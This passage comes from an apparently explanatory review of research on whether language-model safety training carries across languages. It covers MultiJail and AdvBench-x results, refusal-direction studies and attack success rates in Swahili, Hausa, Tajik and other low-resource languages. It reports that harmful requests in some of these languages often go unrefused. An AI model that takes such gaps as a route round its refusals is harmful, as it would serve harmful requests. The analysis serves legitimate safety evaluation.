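$$\big(\beta\, g_L - g_{\text{English}}\big)^2$$

where β is a constant that the researchers choose. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts close to what it was.

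MPO lowered Llama's Swahili rate to 10.8 percent on MultiJail and 5.4 percent on AdvBench-x, so both tests now show a clear improvement. Whether Swahili gained more than English still depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. On MultiJail, Swahili improved by 27.0 points and English by 12.4, but English improved more in log-odds, by 2.0 compared with 1.6 for Swahili.

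This method takes its training target from English, but the training data include translated pairs in Swahili and the other languages tested. The results therefore show that English can guide training in Swahili, but not that training in English alone would have been enough.

*Who Bridges Safety?*, published in August 2026, uses the same two tests to evaluate a newer method. The method fine-tunes under 1 percent of a model's parameters, chosen because they carry safety signals between layers, on safe answers in English and other languages. This is supervised training rather than preference tuning, but the size of the remaining gap between languages again depends on the test. Llama's final unsafe-response rate was 1.5 points higher in Bengali than in English on AdvBench-x and 9.5 points higher on MultiJail.

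The researchers also tested transfer more directly. They trained Gemma 2 9B on every language in their set except one, then tested it in the omitted language. They did this for five languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in each omitted language.

| Missing language | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.8 → 1.4 | 13.0 → 7.3 |
| Korean | 4.8 → 0.6 | 10.2 → 1.9 |
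| Afrikaans | 2.7 → 0.2 | 4.4 → 2.9 |
| Hungarian | 2.1 → 0.6 | 9.2 → 4.4 |
| Nepali | 3.9 → 0.6 | 13.7 → 2.9 |
| Average | 3.7 → 0.7 | 10.1 → 3.9 |

On both tests, safety training reduced unsafe answers in languages absent from the training data, but the languages that improved most differed. Unsafe answers in Afrikaans fell by 93 percent on AdvBench-x, the largest drop of any language, and by 36 percent on MultiJail, the smallest. These percentages come from very few answers, roughly 14 falling to 1 on AdvBench-x and 14 to 9 on MultiJail, so even the ranking of languages within one test is unreliable. The original MultiJail has no Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali version, so the prompts in those languages must be newer translations.

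This is good evidence of transfer from a mixture of languages. It can't show how much of the transfer came from English, because the model trained without Bengali still trained on Nepali, a related language.

In the study's main comparison, the figures for the untuned models, DPO and the other older methods match those in *MPO* to the second decimal place, so they don't independently confirm the Swahili contrast.

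Its tables also give different unsafe-response rates for the untuned Gemma on Bengali MultiJail prompts, 20.3 percent in the main comparison but 13.0 percent in the experiment with missing languages. The model and the test are nominally the same, so the prompts, the sampling of answers or the grading probably changed. The 7-point difference is larger than the gain from many of the tuning methods, and anyone who compares a "before" figure from one set-up with an "after" figure from another could easily mistake such a change for transfer.

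### A shared signal for refusal?

Some researchers look for transfer inside the model instead of grading its answers. They give a model harmful and harmless prompts in one language, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, often called a refusal direction, that marks how the model's state differs when a prompt is harmful:

$$r_L = \text{mean}(\text{harmful prompts in } L) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless prompts in } L)$$

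If English and Thai have nearly parallel refusal directions, the model is probably using a common signal for harm in both.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages from several families. The researchers translated English prompts into 13 languages. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English, so a model can use the same refusal direction in another language and still distinguish them poorly.

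The title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses most harmful requests. This selection excludes the languages where a shared signal is most likely to be missing.

Ivanova (2026) argues in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the earlier study. She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of these four languages, only Belarusian had a refusal direction close to the English one.

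| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |

The last column is a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. Separation and refusal fall together, apart from a small swap between Tajik and Bashkir. The first column counts every answer that isn't a refusal, so it may include nonsense. By a separate measure, attacks in Belarusian succeeded only 16 percent of the time. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, which fits her data better than a universal signal or no signal at all.

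Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less in common between English and four African languages. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each has a literal translation and a version that native speakers adapted to local ways of speaking. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the researchers calculated how much of the English refusal direction remained in each language:

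$$\text{Retained signal} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} = 100 \times \cos\varphi \times \frac{|r_L|}{|r_{\text{English}}|}$$

The dot multiplies two vectors component by component and adds the results, φ is the angle between them, and |r| is a vector's length. A language with the same vector as English scores 100 percent. The score is zero if the vectors are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.

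Suppose the English vector is (10, 0) and the Hausa one is (2, 6). Their dot product is 20, and the English vector's dot product with itself is 100, so Hausa retains 20 percent of the English signal. But the Hausa vector is 6.3 units long, so the model does distinguish harmful from harmless Hausa prompts, mostly along a direction in which the English vector is zero.

With literal translations, the retained signal was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and below zero in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3 percent. Going by the published figures, Llama's Swahili vector was 59 percent as long as its English one, compared with 48 to 57 percent for the other three languages. Swahili therefore stood out mainly because its vector was closer in direction to the English one (a cosine of 0.46), and only slightly because it was longer.

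The exception probably isn't a property of Swahili, since the retained signal for Swahili was negative in both Mistral and Qwen2.5. Adapting the literal translations to local speech changed scores by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in the Swahili–Llama pairing the local version scored slightly higher, at 27.7 percent. Local content can't be the main reason for the weak signals, because the literal translations produced them too.

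The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because they cover mostly different languages and may interpret the same evidence differently. For example, if a language's vector were parallel to the English one but half as long, a researcher who looked only at the angle would report a fully shared direction, while one who used the retained-signal formula would report that half of the signal was missing.

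A weak retained signal doesn't prove that a model answers unsafely. The model could refuse Hausa requests using a signal specific to Hausa, as in the invented example. The reported figures come from a single layer and the last token of each prompt, so a shared signal could appear at other layers or tokens. Models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the measurement before any safety mechanism acts. A model with no refusal signal may also give an answer too garbled to help anyone.

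Oppong and colleagues tried to connect the signal to behaviour without a judge model, which they consider unreliable in these languages. They calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases, which averaged about 1 percent for both literal and local prompts. They interpreted this as a failure to refuse in more than 98 percent of cases, but a model can decline in other words or in a language the list doesn't cover.

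The results by language also fit poorly with the idea that a stronger English signal means more refusals. Hausa had one of the weakest signals, but its standard refusal phrases had the highest probability, at 3.6 percent for literal prompts, compared with 0.2 percent for Swahili. These are averages over several models, so they can't show whether Llama was an exception here too.

The native speakers' observations are more direct evidence. They found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages, as the stronger signal in Swahili would suggest. They also recorded one fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, so poor command of the language doesn't explain every failure. The speakers commented on individual answers but didn't measure rates, and LoDNA still needs graded answers to the same prompts to show how well the internal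 signal predicts harm.

Neither the shared-direction study nor LoDNA compares a model before and after English preference tuning. A weak Hausa signal in a finished model could therefore mean either that English tuning did not transfer to Hausa, or that it strengthened a separate Hausa signal that the comparison with English does not detect.

### Which choices favour which conclusion

The same choices affect results beyond harmful requests. In the Aya experiments, Arabic gained far more from tuning than French did, contrary to what one would expect from simply ranking languages by resources. The matched Qwen3 models lost more safety in English than in other languages. In the Japanese experiments on moral judgements, the source of the judgements mattered more than the language of the training examples.

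Measuring improvement in percentage points favours the language that starts with more unsafe answers. That was Swahili in the MPO experiment but the high-resource group in Krasnodębska and colleagues' RTP-LX test, so scale has no fixed bias towards or against low-resource languages. The table gives an example for each choice.

| Choice | Points towards broad or even transfer | Points towards weak or uneven transfer |
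|---|---|---|
| Task | Continuing toxic text: English DPO cut mGPT's toxicity from 46.8 to 3.9 percent over 17 languages (Li and colleagues) | Responding to harmful requests: RLHF gained 11.4 points in high-resource languages and 2.4 in low-resource ones (Shen and colleagues) |
| Prompts, after English-only DPO | RTP-LX: the 8B model ended safer in low-resource languages (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | RefusEU: the same model ended less safe in them |
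| Prompts, after multilingual DPO | AdvBench-x: Swahili gained 30 points (Zhao and colleagues) | MultiJail: the same model gained less than 1 point in Swahili |
| Languages | Languages the model already handles safely: roughly parallel refusal directions (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*) | Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili: under 10 percent of the English signal in 11 of 12 pairings (Oppong and colleagues) |
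| Scale, for MPO on MultiJail | Percentage points: Swahili gained 27.0 and English 12.4 | Log-odds: Swahili gained 1.6 and English 2.0 |
| Answers in the wrong language | Counted as safe: 3.6 percent of the 8B model's answers to Slovak requests were unsafe after English-only DPO | Counted as failures: at most 23 percent of its Slovak answers could pass |
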